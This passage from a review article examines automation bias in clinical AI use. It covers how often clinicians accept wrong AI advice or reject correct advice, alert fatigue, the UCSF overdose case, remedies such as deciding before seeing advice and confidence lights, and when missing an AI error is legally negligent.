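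Evidence from outside medicine is mostly consistent with this. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people numerical predictions about teachers. Participants in all three were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and those in the study of civil servants were less likely to. Roy and colleagues also cite research in which people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

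However, Gaube's experiment changed only the label on the advice. A label can't reproduce a radiologist's experience of using a tool for six months and seeing it be right, which is the kind of experience that made people check less carefully in the simulator. A tool also comments on every scan without any effort from the doctor, whereas a colleague gives an opinion only now and then, and the doctor can hear whether the colleague sounds unsure. These differences could make wrong advice from software more dangerous in practice, even if doctors would trust the same sentence equally from either source.

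People can also show automation bias without preferring machines to humans, if they stop their own search early because of the advice, as Taib's readers seem to have done to some extent. So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that people in general are willing to accept wrong advice, but this does little to reassure a patient. It also suggests that human second opinions are limited, since a colleague who hears the first doctor's conclusion before looking at the scan may go wrong in the same way.

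### What carries over to practice

In all of these experiments, wrong advice was far more common than it is likely to be in a hospital that has chosen its software sensibly.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Cases with wrong advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | None |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 | Same readers, six weeks earlier |
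| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 radiologists | At least 30% of 200 | Same readers, at least a month earlier |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, half given planted errors | 3 of 6 | None |

By comparison, the bleed detector in the British audit was wrong on about 6% of scans. Frequent errors could distort the results in either direction. Participants who keep seeing bad advice may become wary, and clinicians at work, who seldom see any, would then accept a larger share of it. But planted errors can fall on cases that a competent doctor would get right alone, whereas real tools often fail on cases that doctors also find hard, like the faint bleeds in Stockholm.

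A high rate of accepting errors is also weak evidence about whether patients are better off without the tool. Suppose a tool misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. If readers behaved as they did in Taib's experiment, they would find 71 of those 100 alone and 39 with the tool, a loss of 32. To make up for this, the tool would have to help them find 32 more of the other 900, or between three and four more in every 100, which a decent tool could plausibly do. In Taib's test set, however, the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers, because the researchers had selected cases to include many of its failures. With a tool that missed so many, readers would have to find about 17 more in every 100 of the cancers it did mark.

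Pesapane cites a study, published in the same journal a week after Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible, since radiologists can miss more of the cancers that the tool misses and still find more cancers overall.

The proportion of cancers was also much higher than in real screening, at two-thirds of Taib's cases compared with fewer than one in 100 women who attend screening. Readers who expect many cancers are likely to recall more women, which may be why Taib's readers cleared so few of the normal cases when working alone. The authors called the work a pilot study and advised caution in interpreting it.

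Vignettes leave out other things that matter. The writer has already picked out the relevant facts, and the physician can't examine the patient, order a test or think again the next morning. In practice, doctors can do these things and may discover that a first diagnosis was wrong. But they also have interruptions, other patients and often less than the 12 minutes per case that Qazi's physicians had. It is hard to say which difference matters more. The stakes differ too, because misdiagnosing an invented patient harms no one.

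The model's age matters less than it might seem, because the researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves. GPT-4o's own accuracy therefore has little bearing on whether physicians noticed them. Newer models should make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to spot. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly make bad advice more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

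Field data avoid most of these problems because they involve real errors and real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or to prevent blood clots. The drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

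A quarter is much lower than the error rates among Dratsch's radiologists. It may be closer to what happens when clinicians can easily check the advice, as they can here by comparing the computer's reading with the heart tracing. But this figure covers only software that states a positive diagnosis, so it measures only commission errors. Omission errors are much harder to count in a working hospital. If the software misses a bleed and the doctor agrees with it, the record contains no sign of a mistake until the patient returns or someone rereads the scan. The Stockholm hospital could count its missed bleeds only because specialists reread every scan.

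## How often do clinicians reject right advice?

Clinicians reject a good deal of right advice, even though they also accept much wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from prescribing alerts, because the software records each alert and the doctor's response. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

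An override is often the right decision, for example when the patient has already taken the two drugs together without trouble. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against guidelines and the patient's notes. The overall share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies, and was as low as 0% for single types of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
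|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug risky in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drug risky with poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are wide, partly because hospitals set up their alerts differently and reviewers used different criteria. Even so, clinicians seem to override kidney alerts at least as often as allergy alerts, although reviewers found the kidney overrides much harder to justify. Clinicians who judged each alert on its merits would probably override kidney alerts less often than allergy alerts.

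*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts (78%). Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) appropriate. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. Seeing more alerts may have made those 40 less attentive. But a doctor who keeps renewing one patient's prescription could also trigger many alerts and override them all, possibly for a good reason.

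Newer figures vary just as much. At one specialist hospital, reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54% and mandatory alerts stopped 97%, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% otherwise. This looks more like judgement than habit, though having taken a drug before doesn't prove that it is safe.

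### Why most alerts are false alarms

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many of little value. Even fairly accurate software can cause it, because dangerous prescriptions are rare.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 45 of them along with 597 (6%) of the 9,950 safe ones. Doctors then see 642 alerts, or about one for every 16 prescriptions. Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* (2009) reports a similar real rate, one in 15, for 3.5 million American prescriptions. In this example, 597 of the 642 alerts are wrong, so the false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) is 93%. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 93% of the time, but would let through all 45 dangerous prescriptions that the software had caught.

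The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are using such software well. Suppose the doctors at one hospital override 578 of the 642 alerts (90%), and every alert they override is a false alarm. They act on the other 64, which include all 45 real dangers. The doctors at a second hospital also override 578, but choose them at random, so about 40 of the 45 dangerous prescriptions reach patients.

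Alert fatigue and automation complacency have a similar cause. People check less when they have found that checking rarely changes anything. The same software can produce both. In this example, it gives no alert for 9,358 prescriptions and is wrong about only five of them, so doctors learn to trust it when it gives no alert, as well as to ignore the alerts it does give.

Hospital sepsis alerts have the same problem. If the tool in Mello's example predicts accurately, three out of four patients who only just reach its 25% threshold will not develop sepsis. A hospital may reasonably accept this many false alarms because untreated sepsis is so dangerous. But the nurse will learn that such alerts are usually wrong, and can't easily tell which of these patients will develop sepsis.

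### Correct marks that radiologists ignored

Radiologists also dismiss correct marks on scans. Nishikawa, Schmidt, Linver and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without CAD. Doctors had missed a cancer on 66 of these mammograms when first reading them in practice. The eight radiologists ignored an average of 71% of the software's correct marks. With CAD, their sensitivity to cancer rose by 9.9%, but the rate at which they recalled women for further tests rose by 12.1%.

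These cancers were hard to see, so a radiologist might look carefully at a correct mark and still find nothing suspicious. Radiologists also learn from ordinary screening to expect false marks. Nishikawa's figures in Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?* suggest that about four in 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the radiologist may miss one of the four. CAD makes an average of two false marks per mammogram, so the radiologist has to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark that reveals a missed cancer. Marks were right far more often in the experiment, but the radiologists may have kept their usual habits.

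Modern tools produce fewer false positives, and radiologists seem to reject fewer of their findings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how radiologists at a large academic health system used an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

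The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the tool was reliable or had stopped questioning it. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none. If they were reading similar scans, they can't all have been judging the results well.

The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the positive results. Those who rarely examined images this way and those who did so most often both agreed with only 81%, so they rejected 19%.

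### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In several experiments, doctors using a tool did worse than the tool alone, so they must have rejected some of its right advice.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI model's estimates of how likely each abnormality was. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists adjusted their assessments towards the AI's estimates, but by less than they should have.

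Giving too little weight to good advice can't explain this result, since even a small move towards a better estimate should help on average. The researchers found that radiologists also made a second mistake by treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the chance of an abnormality is 50% before anyone looks, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow raises it to 60%. The AI's estimate is also 60%, because of the same shadow. Two independent signs of that strength would justify an estimate of 69%, but the AI has added no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 60%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not correct this mistake.

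Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, saying that radiology was "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to RSNA. But radiologists in the experiment did better when they could read the patient's history. The AI did not use the history, so a case given to the AI alone would be read without it.

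Early trials of LLMs had similar results. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses of written cases, and that doctors using it did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same cases to 70 other doctors. They had instructed their version of GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements.

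| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the doctors who used it was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the gap in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from how doctors used the model, though the later group also had more experience with AI. Among doctors who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, its opinion led to a better final diagnosis or better next steps in 52 cases and worse ones in 12. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial, in which doctors made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

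A more direct measure is how often doctors correct a mistake after seeing advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who had first made a wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the AI's advice in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the doctor. The AI was presumably wrong in some of the uncorrected cases, so the doctors may have rejected right advice less than half the time.

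Newer models are further ahead of doctors on written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with four general-purpose models on primary care cases. For choosing tests, physicians scored 67 out of 100 and the models scored 72 to 90. For choosing initial treatment, physicians scored 61 and the models scored 63 to 87. The study did not test physicians working with the models. But as models improve, the advice that doctors reject is more likely to be right.

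Better advice doesn't necessarily help doctors recognise their own mistakes. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed rare diseases more accurately with a specialised model and the internet than with the internet alone. The doctors with the model still got about half the cases wrong, and they were highly confident in 66% of those wrong diagnoses, a larger share than among the doctors without it.

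### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

According to passages from the book posted on the blog Isegoria, the error began with two sensible policies. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and doctors had to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kg. His doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, and because the difference was more than 5%, the pharmacist had to ask her to enter the dose again. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so she ordered more than 6,000 mg, or 38½ tablets.

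A doctor at UCSF dismissed a software alert warning of an overdose, and the pharmacist also received an alert and dismissed it. Colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from AHRQ, a US government health agency. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* reports that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000.

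A robot then packed the tablets. The pharmacist told Wachter, in a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because it was so accurate. The nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she instead scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan confirmed a dose of 39 pills. But the scan could only compare the pills with the order, and the order was wrong. Hours after taking them all, the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) reports that he eventually recovered.

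The doctor and the pharmacist rejected a correct alert, and the nurse accepted a wrong order. All three acted as their experience had taught them, since alerts were usually false alarms and barcodes were usually right. The overdose would not have happened if the doctor or the pharmacist had trusted the computer more, or if the nurse had trusted it less. Telling all UCSF staff to be more sceptical of computers might have helped the nurse, but it would have given the doctor and the pharmacist another reason to dismiss the alert.

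### What more scepticism would cost

A legal duty to detect errors could do similar harm if clinicians respond by disagreeing with their tools more often. For example, if a tool is right on 94 of every 100 scans, roughly the rate in the British audit of a bleed detector, a doctor who fears being blamed for its errors might catch three more of the six but also reject one in 20 of its right results, or about five. This would still be worthwhile if the errors were missed bleeds and the rejections led only to five unnecessary repeat scans, but not if the doctor dismissed real bleeds that the tool had found, which a court might also consider negligent.

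The duty should therefore be to tell right advice from wrong, and a lower rate of agreement with the tool is poor evidence that a doctor can do this. Suppose a tool gets six of 100 scans wrong, and two doctors each accept 94 of its results. One might reject the six wrong results and get every scan right. The other might reject six right results, accept all six errors and get 88 scans right, six fewer than if they had accepted every result.

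## What makes AI errors easier to catch?

A good remedy would help clinicians reject more of a tool's wrong advice without also rejecting more of its correct advice. Researchers have tried changing when clinicians see the advice, what comes with it and whether it appears at all. Most of these trials used written cases or photographs, and some contained too little wrong advice to show whether clinicians caught it.

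### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a double read, the clinician interprets the case once without the AI output and again with it. The first reading can't depend on the tool, and a disagreement between that reading and the AI output is a reason to look again. This should help most with omission errors, because the clinician searches the whole scan before learning that the software found nothing. Mock jurors also seem to be more lenient towards doctors who work this way.

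Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters when physicians see an AI's suggestion. They had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two or three of them. Some physicians answered before seeing its suggestion, and others saw it together with the photograph. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion with the photograph did worse. Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, that physicians deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

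The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests the opposite. Overall scores were similar whichever opinion came first, but doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two results are compatible because the researchers planted no errors in GPT-4's advice, and GPT-4 scored 87% alone, so doctors who relied on it usually benefited. Seeing advice early probably helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, so the better order depends on how often the tool fails and how much its failures matter.

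Deciding first also has a drawback specific to chatbots. The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the conversation, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor is therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion by leaving their own diagnoses out of the prompt.

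The main drawback is time. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who decided first took 92 seconds longer per case. Over 40 cases a day, that would add about an hour.

Clinicians who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled by its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions before seeing an LLM's answer. Doctors abandoned their correct answer on 17 of the 48 occasions when the LLM was wrong and they had initially been right.

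### Warning lights and probabilities

A tool could also indicate how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

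According to the trial's registered protocol, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

If the signals made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points, which would be a large effect for such a simple device. But the confidence interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

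A bigger doubt is that researchers planted the errors. A model can fairly easily spot a planted error that it would not have made itself. But other models may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, and one of the three raters was the model that gave the advice. If so, the light would be least reliable where doctors most need it, and a green light on a wrong answer could make them check less than they would with no light.

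Simply displaying a probability may achieve less. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Those who saw its probabilities recovered from 35% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. But they also agreed with fewer of its right answers (55% against 62.5%), and their overall accuracy was no higher. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI without getting much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

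### Tools that stay silent when unsure

Under selective prediction, a tool withholds advice that is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. When developers evaluate such tools, they usually assume that clinicians who get no advice will do as well as they would without the tool. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states.

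The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For each patient, the AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the wrong predictions and a few correct ones that the researchers also withheld.

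| | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians apparently assumed the patient did not have it, even though each had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The conditions the AI did give predictions for may also have come to mind more readily. Missed treatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

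These results are probably close to the best the method can do, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which advice to withhold. A tool in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some bad advice and withhold more good advice.

Familiarity with decision-support tools may help clinicians catch errors. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

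Showing nothing for uncertain cases would be even riskier with a tool like the British bleed detector, which also shows nothing to indicate "no bleed". A radiologist couldn't tell which of these a blank result meant.

### Explanations

Explanations do not always help doctors catch an AI's errors. US regulators, among others, have hoped that a clinician who can see bad reasoning will reject the conclusion. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

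The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure, and about half of them saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

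| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. The error was often visible, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and the highlighted areas were outside them. But a clinician had to know that a bright patch over bone meant the model was basing its prediction on age, and treat that as a reason to discard the prediction.

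Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

#### Reasoning written by an LLM

An LLM can give its reasons in words, which are easier to understand than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, while the other two kinds brought no clear improvement.

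| GPT-4's advice | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses with reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% |

(The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from those where it was wrong. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on it.)

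Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify GPT-4's errors. Their figures don't really support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They accepted right diagnoses more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Each of these two formats included only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

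The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

Physicians in the dermatology experiment seemed to resist errors better. Columbia DBMI reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. But without AI, these physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. According to the trade site DHInsights, the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but their confidence better reflected whether they were right.

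People with less training did worse. Members of the public in the same study lost 21.1 percentage points of accuracy when an LLM explained a wrong answer, compared with 14.6 when they saw only the wrong answer. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students prescribing questions with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Adding probabilities increased the harm from explaining wrong advice from 3.1 points to 6.6. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) also found that misleading explanations lowered students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it.

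#### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can expose an error if it contains a claim the clinician can check without relying on the AI. One doctor in the trial by Everett and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The law school questions also allowed this kind of check, because everything needed to check the reasoning was on the page. On those questions, an LLM's explanations raised recovery from wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%, and agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

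Without such a check, readers tend to judge an explanation by how well it reads. Khanna and colleagues argue that fluency doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, because an LLM produces equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

Citations can mislead doctors who use them to check an AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues had doctors rate whether each cited passage supported an LLM's answer. When the doctors had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the results are a reason for caution with services that cite their sources, such as OpenEvidence. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact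 that settles the question, so finding the right topic in a source is not enough to confirm the advice.

Explanations also do little for the man with the missed bleed, because a "no bleed" result gives the radiologist no particular spot to examine.

### Training and planted errors

There is little evidence that training alone is enough. In the earlier trial with GPT-4o, physicians followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training. Physicians in the traffic-light trial needed at least ten hours of training to take part, and the light still helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot exercise in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a case with a chatbot. The chatbot made them more accurate, but they had all heard the lecture, so its effect is unknown. Skitka's result is still the most encouraging. Teaching students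 about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so training software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could occasionally show a radiologist a false AI mark, or an old scan with a known bleed and no AI mark, and reveal the correct answer before the radiologist signs the report.

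Planting errors would directly address the problem that real ones are rare. The doctor who checked half of all cases caught an average of only 0.8 errors per 1,000 with the more accurate tool. With 18 planted errors added, the same doctor would catch about eight and be reminded regularly that the tool can fail. The hospital would also get a rough estimate of how well its doctors check. A doctor who caught 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

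Planting errors to test doctors has drawbacks. The test cases take up time, a planted error must never reach a patient's record, and doctors who see too many may start rejecting correct advice. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones would also give false reassurance. Experiments such as Dratsch's used planted errors to measure how radiologists perform, so they don't show whether regular exposure would make radiologists better at catching real ones.

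### Time, staff and monitoring

These remedies work only if clinicians have time to use them. Time pressure made the pathologists in Rosbach's study rely more on the AI, and people in the 1993 flight simulation became complacent only when they had other tasks. If a hospital buys a tool to save time and then cuts the time allowed for each scan, its doctors may be unable to do the checking it expects of them.

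Hospitals can also pay specialists to reread scans. In Stockholm, specialists who reread all 3,902 scans found at least 16 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologists had missed, or one for about every 160 to 240 scans. The on-call radiologists had not used the AI tools, so this is only indirect evidence about AI errors, but a careful second reader should catch a missed bleed whatever caused the miss. If the scan is reread a few days later, that may be too late for some patients.

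Some errors are invisible to any one clinician. A doctor who treats a few people over 80 each week is unlikely to notice that a model diagnoses pneumonia too often in that age group. A hospital could find the pattern by comparing the model's predictions with final diagnoses for each age group.

A decline in a tool's accuracy is also easier to detect across many scans than in one radiologist's work. Suppose an update to the bleed detector doubles its wrong "no bleed" results from one in 72 to one in 36. A radiologist who reads 72 scans marked "no bleed" each month and catches every miss would see an average of two misses instead of one, but two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of months even if the tool had not changed. A hospital that reread 1,440 of these scans would expect 40 misses instead of 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

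Comparing tools before buying one can prevent more errors than vigilance afterwards. The best of the three products in the Stockholm study missed about a quarter as many bleeds as either of the others, and a doctor who had used only one of them could not have known how it compared. Monitoring can also reveal where a tool tends to fail, as the British audit did for false marks. Neither study tested whether doctors catch more errors after receiving such information.

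### Which remedies have the best evidence

This ranking orders remedies by the evidence that they help clinicians catch wrong advice. Several remedies are nearly tied, and none of the trials measured harm to real patients.

| Rank | Remedy | Reason for its place | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding first | A randomised trial with a real model's errors found a benefit for physicians and the public | Doctor, if the tool allows it |
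| 2 | Warning lights | One randomised trial found a clear gain, but with planted errors | Developer |
| 3 | Silence when unsure | A larger trial found less unneeded treatment but no fewer missed treatments | Developer |
| 4 | More time and rereading | Indirect evidence, some of it from a working hospital | Hospital |
| 5 | Monitoring | Audits find faulty tools, but effects on clinicians are unknown | Hospital, with data from the developer |
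| 6 | Training | Some benefit for students in a simulator, and little sign of one for physicians | Doctor and hospital |
| 7 | Planted errors | Borrowed from airports, with little evidence from medicine | Hospital and developer |
| 8 | Explanations | Several trials, in most of which they did not help clinicians catch errors | Developer |

Explanations rank last in the table, even though researchers have tested them more than anything else in it. They may still be worth having, since step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate overall, but a hospital shouldn't count on them as a safeguard. Monitoring would rank much higher on a list of ways to protect patients, because it can lead a hospital to replace a bad tool, which leaves fewer errors to catch.

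An individual doctor can do only a few of these things alone, such as forming an answer before asking a chatbot and checking its factual claims against the patient's record. Software can also prevent a doctor from deciding first. The British bleed detector's priority flag revealed a positive result before the radiologist opened the images. Only the hospital or the developer could change that, and hiding the flag would mean losing the faster treatment it was meant to provide.

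## When is failing to notice an AI error negligent?

Missing an AI error is negligent if a competent clinician in the same position would have caught it or taken a precaution that the defendant did not. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, explain that a patient who sues a physician must show that the physician's decision to follow or depart from the tool's output was unreasonable. One doctor can therefore be negligent for accepting a wrong output while another who accepts the same output is not, because only the first had reason to doubt it.

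### From choosing the tool to reading the scan

A court could first ask whether the radiologist should have used the software at all for the man with the head injury. Most diagnostic AI in Britain and the EU needs regulatory approval as a medical device, and Berz argues that using an unapproved tool can be strong evidence of breach. A doctor who relied on a general-purpose chatbot to read the man's scan would start with a weak defence. But approval alone does little to protect a doctor, because it permits use of the tool without showing that relying on it is good practice. Berz gives more weight to endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance for the health service in England.

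The radiologist should also have kept to the tool's intended scope. If the developer had designed and tested the bleed detector for adults, a radiologist who relied on it for a child would have little justification. Some software only sorts the queue so that urgent scans come first, and Berz warns that such software can't absolve a clinician of responsibility for what it misses. If the man's hospital had bought its software only for sorting, the radiologist could not treat the absence of a flag as a second reading of the scan.

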